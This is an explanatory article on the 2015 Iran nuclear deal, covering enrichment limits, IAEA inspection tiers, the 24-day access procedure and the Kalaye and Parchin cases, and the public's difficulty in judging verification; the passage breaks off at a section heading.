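# The 2015 Iran nuclear deal and the argument over inspections the public could not judge

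## What did the 2015 deal ask inspectors to check, and who had to accept it?

Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, together with the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the other parties agreed to lift sanctions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body in Vienna, was responsible for checking the limits. Its inspectors verify that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons.

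Iran joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 and had been under such checks since 1974, when its safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect. Safeguards are the measures the agency uses to confirm that nobody has diverted nuclear material. The dispute began in 2002, when evidence of nuclear facilities that Iran had not reported became public. Tariq Rauf recounts in *Resolving concerns about Iran's nuclear programme* that the IAEA's governing board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in 2005, and that the UN Security Council adopted six resolutions between 2006 and 2010, with sanctions attached. An interim accord in November 2013 froze most of the programme while negotiators worked on a lasting one.

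### Reactor fuel and bomb material

Most of the argument was about enriching uranium. Natural uranium is a mixture of two isotopes, 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, and only uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction on its own. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5%, while bomb designers want 90% or more.

Since the two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, a plant has to separate them by their tiny difference in weight. The physicist John Holdren explains the usual method in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026). Operators feed uranium hexafluoride gas into centrifuges whose rotors spin at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The heavier molecules move towards the wall, leaving the gas near the axis very slightly richer in uranium-235. Operators therefore link hundreds or thousands of centrifuges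 into a cascade, in which each one passes its richer gas to the next.

The same centrifuges, connected differently, can produce either fuel for a power station or the roughly 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium needed for a bomb, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Uranium Enrichment* (2021). Holdren estimates that about 2,900 modern centrifuges could keep one large reactor in fuel or enrich enough uranium for roughly 15 to 30 bombs a year.

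Most of the work of enriching uranium happens early. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. To reach 5%, a plant must remove about 860 of the other atoms, leaving 140. To get from there to 90%, it has to remove only another 130 or so. These numbers are rough because real plants lose some uranium-235 along the way, but the proper calculation also shows that most of the work comes early. Holdren measures the effort in separative work units, the standard measure of how much sorting a product requires. Producing a kilogram of 93% uranium from natural uranium takes about 202 units, and 144 of them, or 71%, are done by the time the material reaches 5%. At 20%, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says, about 90% of the effort is over. Uranium enriched to 5% or 20% is therefore much closer to bomb material than it sounds.

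### The limits, and what Iran got for them

The negotiators therefore capped the level of enrichment, the size of the stockpile and the number of centrifuges. The full text, annexed to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), limited enrichment to 3.67% and the stockpile to 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, both for 15 years. For ten years Iran could enrich with no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest model, at its main plant at Natanz. Another 1,044 could stay at Fordow, a second plant, but with no uranium in the building. The White House's *The Historic Deal that Will Prevent Iran from Acquiring a Nuclear Weapon* described a cut from nearly 20,000 centrifuges to 6,104, or about two thirds, and a 98% cut in the stockpile.

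The permitted 300 kilograms of gas contains about 200 kilograms of uranium, and at 3.67% enrichment roughly 7.4 kilograms of that is uranium-235. A bomb with 25 kilograms of 93% enriched uranium contains about 23 kilograms of uranium-235, so even with perfect separation the permitted stock would have yielded only about a third of one weapon. The White House estimated that the limits together lengthened Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to a year or more. Breakout time doesn't include building the bomb itself, and Holdren reports estimates of between a month and a year for that step.

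Nuclear weapons can also be made with plutonium. Iran agreed to remove the core vessel of its unfinished reactor at Arak, fill its openings with concrete, rebuild the reactor to a design that would not produce weapon-grade plutonium, and ship all its spent fuel abroad.

In exchange, the EU and the United States would lift their nuclear-related sanctions and the Security Council would end its own, though Washington kept its sanctions over terrorism, missiles and human rights. The relief, worth a great deal of money, would begin only after the IAEA reported that Iran had completed its first steps. A procedure known as snapback could reverse it. If a participant complained to the Security Council of a serious breach, the Council would have 30 days to pass a resolution *continuing* the relief. Otherwise its old sanctions would return, so any permanent member could restore them by vetoing the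 resolution.

### Three layers of monitoring

The IAEA was not a party to the deal, and much of its work in Iran would continue what it had been doing for years. *Inspections and Monitoring*, a chapter in a guide to the agreement from Harvard's Belfer Center, sorts the checks into three tiers.

The deal's inspections built on Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement, which lasts as long as Iran stays in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agreement requires Iran to declare all its nuclear material, where it is and what it is for, and inspectors check the declaration. In 2015 the declaration covered 18 facilities and 9 other locations, all 9 in hospitals.

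The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that many states have signed, widens what a state must declare to include uranium mines, research that involves no nuclear material, and factories that make enrichment equipment. It also lets inspectors into any part of a declared nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there, and gives them some access beyond declared sites.

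It was not entirely clear how long this second tier would last. President Obama, in the White House's *Statement by the President on Iran* (2015), called inspectors' access to suspicious locations "permanent", but the JCPOA's timed procedure for such access would lapse after 15 years. The ordinary safeguards agreement would still let the IAEA seek a "special inspection" of an undeclared site, but it set no deadline for settling a dispute over one. Broader and more routine access depended on the protocol. The Belfer chapter likewise described Iran's adherence to the protocol as permanent while Iran remained in the treaty, but Iran had promised only to apply the protocol provisionally and, within eight years, to *seek* ratification by its parliament. Mark Hibbs and Andreas Persbo (2015), in *Verification in Iran*, pointed out that no clause required the protocol ever to enter into force. Their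 reading fits the text better, and Iran's record gives it some weight. Iran had signed the protocol in 2003, applied it for a time and stopped in 2006, as Katzman and Kerr (2015) record in *Iran Nuclear Agreement*.

The third tier existed only in the JCPOA, and each of its measures had its own term:

| Measure special to the JCPOA | Duration |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of all uranium ore concentrate, mined in Iran or imported | 25 years |
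| Inventory and surveillance of centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows, and of the equipment for making them | 20 years |
| Daily access to Natanz on request, and continuous monitoring of the centrifuges in storage | 15 years |
| Online enrichment monitors and electronic seals | 15 years or longer |
| Timed procedure for disputes over access to undeclared sites | 15 years |
| Official channel for nuclear-related purchases abroad | 10 years |

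The enrichment monitors were among the new measures. Inspectors had relied on samples sent to a laboratory, which is precise but slow. According to Physics Today's *Experts say Iran nuclear agreement is sufficiently verifiable*, the new devices sit in tamper-proof housings on the enrichment plant's pipes and use gamma radiation to measure the level of enrichment continuously. The IAEA planned to keep some sampling alongside them. Monitoring was still limited because the readings went to inspectors at the site rather than straight to Vienna, and Iran would generally admit inspectors only from countries with which it had diplomatic relations, which ruled out Americans.

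The measures made most sense in combination. With inspectors following the ore from the mine, the gas through the plant and the rotors out of the workshop, Iran could divert little from any of these without a high risk of discovery. To enrich uranium in secret, it would need a second, hidden supply chain with its own uranium source, conversion plant, centrifuges and metal workshop. The Belfer chapter judged this very unlikely to succeed as long as Western intelligence agencies kept watching.

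According to the same chapter, inspectors could count the centrifuges Iran declared but might not be able to establish that it had declared them all. Machines that make centrifuge parts can also make missile parts, and Iran did not have to open its missile factories. Confidence was high at declared sites and lower everywhere else, which is why so much of the later dispute concerned sites Iran had not declared.

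### Who had to say yes

The deal passed through the Security Council, the US Congress and Iran's parliament in about three months. The main dates in 2015 were these:

- **2 April:** Iran and the six powers agree a framework in Lausanne.
- **22 May:** the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act becomes US law.
- **14 July:** negotiators conclude the JCPOA.
- **19 July:** Obama sends it to Congress, which has 60 days to review it.
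- **20 July:** the Security Council endorses it unanimously.
- **10 September:** a Senate move to force a vote on disapproval wins 58 to 42, two short of the 60 it needs.
- **11 September:** the House of Representatives rejects a bill approving the deal, 162 to 269.
- **17 September:** the review period ends.
- **13 October:** Iran's parliament approves the deal, 161 to 59 with 13 abstentions. The Guardian Council, which reviews legislation, follows a day later.
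- **18 October:** "Adoption Day", when the deal takes effect.

On these figures, most members of both chambers opposed the deal, but it went ahead because the US Congress's *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015* allowed it to start without a vote. To stop the president from lifting sanctions Congress had imposed, Congress had to enact a resolution of disapproval, which Obama had promised to veto. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Congressional Action in Relation to a Nuclear Agreement with Iran* (2015) explains that opponents needed three fifths of the Senate to reach a vote, then two thirds of each chamber to override the veto. Supporters could therefore block the resolution with 41 senators, and they had 42.

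Iran's parliament did vote in favour, but with conditions. The bill that the Guardian Council passed allowed inspectors to visit military sites only with the approval of Iran's Supreme National Security Council. The two legislatures thus accepted somewhat different ideas of what inspectors would be allowed to do.

### Three reasons why people could not judge the inspections

Obama told Americans that the deal was "not built on trust; it is built on verification." This fairly describes how Washington meant to deal with Tehran, but it is less helpful to voters. Those who cannot tell whether the verification is any good still have to trust somebody, whether the IAEA, the government's scientists or a politician who vouches for them. Verification can be called opaque when most of the people who have to accept it cannot assess whether it is adequate, and it can be opaque for quite different reasons.

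One reason the public could not judge the inspections was that the agreement was technically difficult. It ran to 159 pages, much of it about cascades, rotor bellows and heavy water. Holdren wrote for readers "willing to put up with a bit of arithmetic", but still left out the formula for separative work and sent them to an online calculator. Effort and good teaching can overcome at least some of this difficulty.

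Some of the evidence was also secret. The Review Act required the Secretary of State to assess whether the United States could verify Iran's compliance, and to put some of the supporting intelligence in a classified annex. Iran and the IAEA also had confidential documents about past weapons research, and the House resolved by 245 votes to 186 that the president had not sent it everything the Act required. Secrecy and the difficulty of the science affected different people. A senator could attend a classified briefing without understanding the science, while a university physicist who understood it might never see the annex.

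The experts also disagree with one another. A careful reader could settle their dispute over whether the Additional Protocol is permanent by checking the text. It is harder to settle whether a given delay would let Iran clean up a secret site, because that depends on what Iran might be hiding and how well. Even if every document were published, a layperson who read them all would still have to decide which specialist to believe.

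### Acceptance and good reason to accept

Calling an inspection system politically legitimate may mean that people in fact accept it as rightful, which votes, polls and conduct can show, or that they have good reason to accept it, which takes an argument. Either can be true without the other. People may reject sound inspections because they distrust the president who negotiated them, or accept weak ones because their party does. People also don't always need to understand the details to have good reason to accept something. Patients accept surgery they could not evaluate, often reasonably, if they have grounds for thinking that the surgeon is competent and would be caught out if she were not. Whether the public of 2015 had such grounds for relying on the IAEA, or on anyone else, is a separate question from how many of them supported the deal.

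The Review Act's voting rules decided whether the deal would stand, whatever reasons members of Congress had for their votes. The Act also addressed those reasons by requiring a demanding verification assessment, in which the Secretary of State had to assume that Iran could use every means of concealment the agreement did not expressly forbid. But part of the evidence was in a classified annex, so a citizen who wanted to know whether the 42 senators had judged well could examine only some of what they had to go on.

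## How could inspectors enter a suspected secret site, and was 24 days too long?

In *Iran Ain’t Gonna Sneak Out Under This Deal* (2015), James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, counted four facilities where Iran had enriched uranium, three of which it had failed to declare as IAEA rules required. He thought an Iran set on a bomb might well use a secret site again, because inspectors would almost certainly catch an attempt at Natanz quickly. The JCPOA's rules for getting inspectors into an undeclared site take up five paragraphs in Section Q of Annex I. The text was public, yet ministers, senators and newspapers gave very different accounts of what it required.

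### The procedure in Section Q

Under the text that the UN Security Council endorsed, the IAEA had to begin by telling Iran what worried it about a place and asking for clarification. Iran had no deadline for its answer. If the answer did not settle the matter, the IAEA could request access, giving its reasons in writing and making "relevant information" available. The 24 days ran from that request:

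- **Days 1 to 14:** Iran and the IAEA try to agree. Iran can admit the inspectors or propose some other way of settling the concern.
- **Days 15 to 21:** if they fail, the members of the Joint Commission, the body of participants that handled disputes, consult with Iran and advise on "the necessary means" of resolving the matter.
- **Days 22 to 24:** Iran carries out what the commission has advised.

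The commission's eight members were Iran, the six powers and the EU. Under *JCPOA Annex IV*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), each member had one vote, and decisions on access disputes needed either consensus or five votes in favour. The United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and the EU could together overrule Iran even if Russia and China sided with it. If any of the five had abstained, the others would have needed Russia's or China's vote. The commission's work was confidential unless its members decided otherwise, so the public might never have learned how anyone voted.

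The Bipartisan Policy Center's critique *Iran Deal Limits Inspectors’ Access to Suspicious Sites* pointed out that the "necessary means" did not have to be a visit. Robert Einhorn, who had negotiated with Iran for the State Department until 2013, took a more favourable view in Brookings' *Debating the Iran nuclear deal* (2015). He thought the vote settled the old worry that Iran could keep inspectors out of military bases altogether, since a majority could demand access and Iran would face renewed sanctions if it refused. These readings are compatible, because a majority of five members could either insist on a visit or accept a quiet compromise.

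Section Q supplemented the Additional Protocol, which lets the IAEA request access to any location it specifies at 24 hours' notice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. Once inside, inspectors can examine records, look around, measure radiation and take samples. But the protocol sets no deadline by which a state that refuses access must grant it, and Iran had refused or delayed access often enough for this to matter.

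The 24 days were the longest a dispute could last before Iran was in breach, though some people described them as a notice period. The Intercept's *Why Is Iran’s Refusal to Allow No-Notice Inspections Legit* (2015) reported a complaint by Naftali Bennett, an Israeli minister, that inspectors would have to notify Iran 24 days in advance. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015) asked why the deal had stretched the protocol's 24 hours to 24 days. Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz, a physicist who had helped negotiate the deal, gave the official answer in *Secretary of Energy Ernest Moniz's Testimony Before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee* (2015), which was that the 24-hour baseline had not changed and the new procedure was a way to end disputes about it.

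Moniz was right about the law, because Section Q applied "without prejudice" to the protocol. But the critics had a point in practice, since Iran could turn away inspectors who came with 24 hours' notice, delay them for another three weeks and still be within the JCPOA's timetable. David Albright, a former weapons inspector in Iraq who headed the Institute for Science and International Security, told the Senate in *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)* (2015) that the other powers should respond to any delay beyond 24 hours, for instance by slowing nuclear cooperation and holding up export approvals.

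Albright could find no technical basis for the 24-day figure. Iran had asked for three months and its opponents for a few days at most. When partners objected that 24 days was too long, American officials replied that it was what they had been able to get.

### From first suspicion to sanctions

To see how long Iran could refuse access, suppose the IAEA raises a concern on 2 March, Iran's explanations over the next month satisfy nobody, and Iran then resists at every stage.

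| Date | What happens | Days since the request |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The IAEA explains its concern and asks for clarification | – |
| 1 April | The IAEA requests access in writing | 0 |
| 15 April | Talks between Iran and the IAEA run out of time | 14 |
| 22 April | Five members of the Joint Commission advise Iran to admit inspectors | 21 |
| 25 April | Iran has not complied, and the United States files a formal complaint | 24 |
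| 10 May | The commission has not resolved the complaint; foreign ministers and an advisory board take it up | 39 |
| 25 May | Their 15 days end, and the commission considers the board's opinion | 54 |
| 30 May | The United States notifies the Security Council | 59 |
| 29 June | The Council has not voted to continue the sanctions relief, and the old sanctions return at midnight | 89 |

Most of the rival figures of 2015 come from stopping this calendar at different points. The Bipartisan Policy Center counted 54 days, which leaves out the commission's last five. *Iran Inspections in 24 Days*, a Wall Street Journal opinion piece by Fradkin and Libby, gave the highest figure, concluding that "63 or even 78 days" might pass, plus several periods with no time limit. The 78-day figure soon appeared in an Algemeiner headline, *Iran Could Stall IAEA Inspectors More Than 78 Days Under Nuclear Deal*.

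Fradkin and Libby didn't show their addition, but the steps they listed produce both of their totals, 63 and 78 days. They allowed 14 days for talks with the IAEA, 7 for consultation with the commission and another 7 for its advice, which makes 28. The formal complaint then took either 35 days or 50. They were wrong to count the commission's consultation and advice separately, because the JCPOA allowed 7 days for both. The 50 days also assume that the advisory board would sit after the foreign ministers, but the text has it working "in parallel with (or in lieu of)" them. Correcting both mistakes and adding the three days for compliance that their totals omit gives 59 days from request to Security Council.

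Their broader claim, that Iran might hold out for three months or more, is sounder than their calculation. They stopped counting when the complaint reached the Security Council, but sanctions would return only 30 days later, on day 89, and the month of explanations in March would add to that. Senator Bob Corker, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, also objected to the opening stage. "It's not just 24 days," he said in The New York Times' *Provision in Iran Accord Is Challenged by Some Nuclear Experts* (2015), because the IAEA would first have to tell Iran what it was looking for. This was a fair reading of the text. The length of this stage would depend largely on the agency's patience, since nothing obliged it to keep waiting for better explanations.

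Still, a delay after day 24 would differ from an earlier one, because from 25 April Iran would be openly in breach, with every government watching the site, and Washington could restore its own sanctions within days. Einhorn also thought the United States could take strong intelligence straight to the Security Council without waiting for an inspection. The resolution supports him, because it requires only a notification. The JCPOA is less clear, because it calls for a complaining state to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust the earlier steps.

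### "Anytime, anywhere"

The 24 days might have caused less anger if officials had not promised something that sounded quicker. On 6 April 2015, four days after the Lausanne framework, CNN asked Obama's deputy national security adviser, Ben Rhodes, about an Israeli demand that inspectors be able to go anywhere, anytime. Rhodes said they would have such access to Iran's nuclear facilities. The same day, an Israeli interviewer asked him whether the IAEA could visit anywhere, anytime. He answered, "Yes, if we see something we want to inspect", then explained that for a suspicious military site the United States would go through the agency. Jacobson (2015) reports both exchanges in *Marco Rubio says Iran deal breaks 'anytime, anywhere' inspection promise*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

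Two weeks later, on 20 April, Moniz was blunter, telling Bloomberg's journalists, "We expect to have anywhere, anytime access," according to Snyder and Lakshmanan's *U.S. Energy Secretary*. *Inspectors Need Full Access in Iran Nuclear Deal, Moniz Says* (MFS The Other News, 2015), a longer extract from the story, also quotes him as saying that inspections of suspect places would follow "a well-defined process with a well-defined end time". Other officials were more careful that month. When PBS asked Secretary of State John Kerry whether inspections would be "anywhere, anytime", he talked about a mechanism for resolving disputes. The lead negotiator, Wendy Sherman, would not say how much notice Iran would get because the two sides were still negotiating it, according to Grabien's *Obama’s Lead Negotiator Won’t Say How Much Notice Iran Will Get*.

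Once the deal was public, the officials backed away from the phrase. Rhodes said the administration had never sought the right to go anywhere in the country and look at whatever it wanted. Sherman called the phrase rhetorical, in remarks quoted on the conservative blog Power Line. Moniz kept it but redefined it. In an NPR interview, transcribed in Milwaukee Public Media's *U.S. Energy Secretary* (2015), he said he had meant a defined process over a finite period, and "that's what anytime means". Obama now spoke of access "where necessary, when necessary", which The Wall Street Journal's *The Iranian Inspections Mirage* (2015) mocked as "carefully finessed". Kerry said in Washington Examiner's *Kerry on Iran inspections* (2015) that neither he nor Obama had ever promised such inspections, and that Moniz had used the phrase before joining the negotiations.

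Kerry's version is the hardest to defend. Bloomberg's report of 20 April described Moniz as having already taken part in the talks. Kerry also said that no country had "anywhere, anytime" inspections, but Albright named two that had come close. Inspectors had prompt access in Iraq in the 1990s and early 2000s, and South Africa invited them to come anywhere, anytime "within reason", meaning not in the middle of the night. Neither was much of a model for Iran, since Iraq had lost a war and South Africa had already given up its bombs and wanted to prove it.

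Moniz has a better defence, because in April he mentioned a process and an end time. But few people who heard "anytime" would have imagined a wait of more than three weeks. Jacobson rated Senator Marco Rubio's charge of a broken promise "Half True" because the White House had usually said only that inspections would be "intrusive". He counted the two remarks by Rhodes but left out the one by Moniz, which would have helped Rubio. The other side also quoted selectively. In the Senate on 22 July, Cornyn (2015), in *Nuclear Agreement with Iran*, set Moniz's words against Kerry's denial but read out only the first half of what Moniz had said. Later in the same debate, Senator John Barrasso gave the correct total of 24 days but allotted 17 of them to the Joint Commission instead of 7. He said the US ambassador to the UN had told him that the deal's greatest weakness was its complexity.

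Inspectors may not have needed the right to enter any site immediately. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supported the deal, told Jacobson that no sovereign state would accept unlimited access and that it would waste the inspectors' time. Acton pointed out that the IAEA could not search every building in Iran, so even with the right to enter any of them at once, it would need evidence about where to look. William Tobey, a former US nuclear security official, also thought instant access would not be enough, but in *The Iranian Nuclear-Inspection Charade* (2015) he took this as a reason to oppose the deal. He wanted Iran to make a complete and correct declaration of its nuclear activities and help the IAEA check it.

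### How sampling works

The administration's case for 24 days rested on environmental sampling. Inspectors wipe floors, walls, machines and ducts with clean cloths, then seal the cloths in bags to prevent contamination. Davenport and Kimball, in *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, July 30*, say that samples from a sensitive site would probably be divided into six packages. Three would go to the IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria and two to a network of about 16 laboratories in different countries. The last would stay under joint IAEA and Iranian seal in case anyone disputed the result.

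Uranium is messy to work with. If uranium hexafluoride gas leaks from a pipe, it reacts with moisture in the air to form tiny solid particles, which drift into cracks and ventilation ducts and stick to clothes and shoes. Cutting or machining uranium metal also makes dust. Radioactive decay is too slow to remove this evidence, because uranium-235 takes about 700 million years to lose half its atoms. Anyone hiding the work has to remove the particles physically, and missing a few may be enough to reveal it. A particle of uranium oxide a thousandth of a millimetre across contains around ten billion uranium atoms, enough for a laboratory to sort them by weight and measure the share of uranium-235.

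Measuring that share makes the method useful. Ordinary soil and dust contain some uranium, so finding a trace of it proves little. But a particle with 3% or 50% uranium-235, far above the natural level, has been through an enrichment plant somewhere. The result doesn't reveal which plant, or when. Particles can travel on second-hand equipment, so a state caught with them can blame the supplier.

### Kalaye Electric, 2003

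Both sides in 2015 cited the same case. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, alleged that Iran had a secret enrichment programme. By February 2003 the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran, was under suspicion, and the IAEA asked to see it. Iran admitted making centrifuge parts there. The IAEA (2003) reported in June that Iran said it had used no nuclear material in developing its centrifuges, at Kalaye or anywhere else, and had done all its testing by simulation.

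Iran allowed a limited visit in March and a fuller one in May, but did not let inspectors take swipe samples until 9 to 12 August. By then they could see "considerable modification" of the site since March. The Arms Control Association reported that this might spoil the results, but on 16 September the IAEA told Iran that the samples contained particles of low enriched and highly enriched uranium that did not match anything Iran had declared. Iran blamed contaminated imports, an explanation the IAEA later found plausible for most of the highly enriched particles. But in October Iran also admitted that it had tested centrifuges at Kalaye with uranium hexafluoride.

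Moniz cited this case to senators as proof that 24 days was short enough, since Iran had had six months to clean up and inspectors still caught it. But Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, told the New York Times that Iran had left no trace of enrichment where it had renovated the building. The uranium turned up in parts that it had not renovated. Albright testified that one of these was a ventilation duct that the Iranians had neglected to replace.

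These accounts do not contradict each other, because Iran failed to clean the whole site in six months but cleaned some rooms in much less time. We can learn a good deal from Kalaye about an improvised clean-up of a building not designed to be cleaned, but much less about a site prepared in advance for a quick exit. Heinonen and Albright expected Iran to have that kind of site next time, and Albright told the New York Times, "You can't count on them to make a mistake."

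The other precedents are mixed. Syria tried to clear away the remains of a reactor that Israel had bombed in 2007, but the IAEA still found nuclear material. At Lavizan-Shian, a site in Tehran where Iran had allegedly housed military nuclear research, Iran demolished the buildings in late 2003 and scraped away the earth, and the IAEA found no evidence of nuclear material afterwards. That result is hard to interpret, because there may never have been any to find. Iran also had many months for the work, and it could hardly have levelled a site in 24 days without someone noticing.

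### What could Iran have hidden?

There was little disagreement that a large enrichment plant would be hard to conceal. Moniz said that even if Iran painted the floors, it would be "virtually impossible to clean up that place", according to the transcript in Grabien's *Kerry*. Heinonen agreed that Iran could not erase a sizable facility in three weeks without leaving traces. Albright listed reactors, large-scale uranium conversion and plants with thousands of centrifuges among the things that would be difficult to hide.

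Albright disagreed with the administration about small plants. He thought Iran could probably remove tens or even a few hundred advanced centrifuges within 24 days if it had installed them in a building designed for rapid removal and sealed to contain leaks. Acton thought a perfect clean-up would take many months, if it was possible at all. An Energy Department official told the New York Times that it would be like trying to get all the grease off a car with 100,000 miles on it.

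A plant of that size could matter, depending on the uranium it started with. If it had 300 centrifuges and each did five separative work units a year, a common estimate for Iran's second-generation model, it would do 1,500 units a year. One bomb takes about 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium. At Holdren's rate of about 202 units per kilogram, making that much from natural uranium takes roughly 5,000 units, or more than three years of the plant's work. Starting with uranium already enriched to 5%, the plant would need only about 1,450 units and could finish in a year. But Iran's permitted stockpile was too small for a bomb and closely watched, so Iran would also have had to make more uranium feed in secret.

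Experts disagreed in a similar way about uranium metal. Heinonen worried less about hidden enrichment plants than about small but important work such as making a weapon's uranium components. He said the longer timetable lowered the chance of detection "exactly where the system is weakest". The Energy Department official replied that producing uranium metal also causes contamination. Nobody had a test case to settle this, and the answer depends on how well Iran could contain the dust and how much of the building it was willing to discard.

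A small workshop making centrifuge parts is a harder case for inspectors, because shaping a rotor from steel or carbon fibre requires no uranium, so sampling would find no traces of it. The Energy Department's assurance covered only centrifuges that Iran had tested. Supporters of the deal, as Einhorn summarised them, still thought that Iran could not hide a workshop in 24 days. Albright thought it probably could hide a small one. They disagreed about whether anyone would see Iran remove the machines. Kerry said that American intelligence would know what Iran was doing during the 24 days. Einhorn agreed that intelligence had spotted clean-up work before, at the Parchin military site among others, but warned that nobody could count on it every time.

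The inspection system was weakest at detecting weapons experiments that used no nuclear material. The JCPOA banned Iran from modelling nuclear explosions on computers and, unless the Joint Commission approved them for other purposes, from developing the multi-point detonators that set off a bomb's explosives together. Einhorn conceded that the critics were right about such small-scale work, and Albright thought Iran could probably disguise explosives tests. Even the Energy Department official accepted that Iran might hide early work on explosive triggers. He expected the work to become detectable later, when the tests began to use uranium and spread it "all over the place".

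The Bipartisan Policy Center considered this gap serious enough to count against the deal. Iran already knew how to enrich uranium, and after 15 years it would be free to do so on an industrial scale. Learning how to build the weapon was the most useful thing it could do in secret in the meantime, and also the thing it was least likely to get caught doing. Einhorn replied that a shorter deadline would not have solved the problem. Inspectors who arrived within a week, or even within several days, could still come too late to detect small experiments that involved no nuclear material. A few minutes' warning might be enough to hide computer modelling. He thought governments would have to rely on their intelligence services, controls over what Iran could buy and the threat of severe penalties.

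The experts agreed on more than the headlines suggested. They thought Iran could not erase the evidence of a large uranium plant in 24 days, but could probably erase that of small experiments without uranium. Einhorn, who supported the deal, said that a shorter limit "would have been desirable", and Albright, whose institute took no position on the deal, would have preferred something close to 24 hours. They all expected inspectors to depend on intelligence agencies for leads. They disagreed about small, well-prepared sites, and about how much the work Iran could hide would help it get a bomb.

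The public could not easily learn this from politicians. Obama told reporters that a nuclear programme was "not something you hide in a closet" and that nuclear material leaves a trace. This was true, but it did not cover the cases that most worried Heinonen and Albright. Moniz was more exact, and expressed strong confidence only about nuclear materials. When NPR asked him whether a country could dismantle and hide "something consequential" in 24 days, he again answered about nuclear materials. Listeners would have noticed what he left out only if they knew that weapons work can advance far without uranium. Cornyn made the opposite mistake when he told the Senate that Iran could cheat "with near impunity".

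### The cost of making a request

Iran might have avoided detection by cleaning up a site, but the Bipartisan Policy Center raised a different worry, that the IAEA might hesitate to use Section Q at all. The agency had to show Iran the basis for its suspicion. That evidence would often have come from a foreign intelligence service, which might have withheld it to keep Iran from seeing it. If Iran formally refused access, all UN sanctions could also return and the deal could collapse, and few officials would want to risk that over a small building.

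The first objection applies to almost any inspection that starts from a tip. Acton thought that the IAEA needed preliminary evidence in any case, and the deal entitled Iran only to "relevant information", which need not include the source. The second is harder to answer, because the JCPOA had no official penalty short of restoring every UN sanction. Governments could devise smaller penalties themselves, and Albright urged them to do so in advance. He also wanted the IAEA to request access to sites associated with Iran's past weapons work soon after the deal took effect, because he expected the other powers to become less vigilant as their trade with Iran grew.

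## Which inspection arrangements were kept secret, and why?

Parchin, a military complex near Tehran, was the most contested site associated with Iran's past weapons work. The IAEA investigated Parchin in 2015 under terms that the agency and Iran had set out in a confidential document. These terms were different from those in Section Q, which was public, although people disagreed about what it meant. A second confidential document covered the rest of the evidence about past weapons work. Congress reviewed the deal without receiving either document.

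### The evidence about past weapons work

The IAEA calls this evidence the "possible military dimensions" of Iran's programme. According to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015), the agency began to worry in 2002 that bodies linked to Iran's military were doing undisclosed nuclear work, including on a missile warhead. In November 2011 it set out its information under 12 headings, from detonators to computer models of an explosion. The information came from the agency's own inquiries, Iran and other governments. The agency found it "overall, credible" and said it suggested that Iran had run an organised programme until late 2003 and might have continued some of the work afterwards. Iran said the allegations rested on false intelligence from the United States, Israel and other adversaries.

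The suspicion about Parchin was that Iran had tested implosion there, the process in which explosives squeeze a bomb's metal core evenly from all sides. Engineers can run such tests with another dense metal in place of the uranium, using very fast instruments to check that the shock is symmetrical. Governments had given the agency satellite images and other information suggesting that Iran installed a large cylinder at Parchin in 2000 and then put up a building around it. The cylinder seemed to match a design for containing blasts of up to 70 kilograms of high explosive. This sort of weapons work is the hardest for inspectors to detect, because it need not leave any uranium behind.

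In February 2012 the agency asked to see the building, but Iran did not let it in. Over the next few years, commercial satellite images appeared to show Iran shrouding the building, replacing its outer walls and part of its roof, demolishing five other structures and scraping away the ground nearby. Large amounts of liquid ran out of the building. Meanwhile, ten rounds of talks achieved nothing. Under a new framework agreed in November 2013, Iran carried out all 15 measures about its declared programme, but by July 2015 it had carried out only one of the three about weapons.

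### The Road-map

On 14 July 2015, the day negotiators concluded the JCPOA, the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, and the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Ali Akbar Salehi, signed the *Road-map for the Clarification of Past and Present Outstanding Issues* (2015), a timetable for finishing the investigation. It gave Iran until 15 August to provide written explanations and the IAEA until 15 September to reply with questions. All the work had to be done by 15 October, and Amano would deliver a final assessment by 15 December. The Road-map mentions a "separate arrangement" for the outstanding issues in its first paragraph and another for Parchin in its fifth, but gives no details of either.

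The agency had to negotiate special terms to enter a building on a military base because it had little power to insist on access. As Hibbs and Persbo pointed out, Iran would not start applying the Additional Protocol until 2016, so for these five months the IAEA could rely only on the ordinary safeguards agreement and whatever Iran chose to permit. The JCPOA, with its 24-day process, would not take effect until three days after the Road-map's October deadline.

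The JCPOA required Iran to complete the Road-map's steps before it received any sanctions relief. But the Arms Control Association's *Frequently Asked Questions* said that relief did not depend on the IAEA's final report, and that nobody should expect a full confession from leaders who had spent years denying that they wanted a bomb. The Obama administration likewise told Congress that an Iranian admission was unlikely and "not necessary" for verifying the new commitments, since it already knew enough about the old programme. Albright disagreed, because he thought the United States might not know what work Iran had continued after 2003, how far it had got, where it had done the work or who had done it. Without Iran's help, he argued, the IAEA would find it nearly impossible to establish that such work had stopped.

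### What US officials had seen

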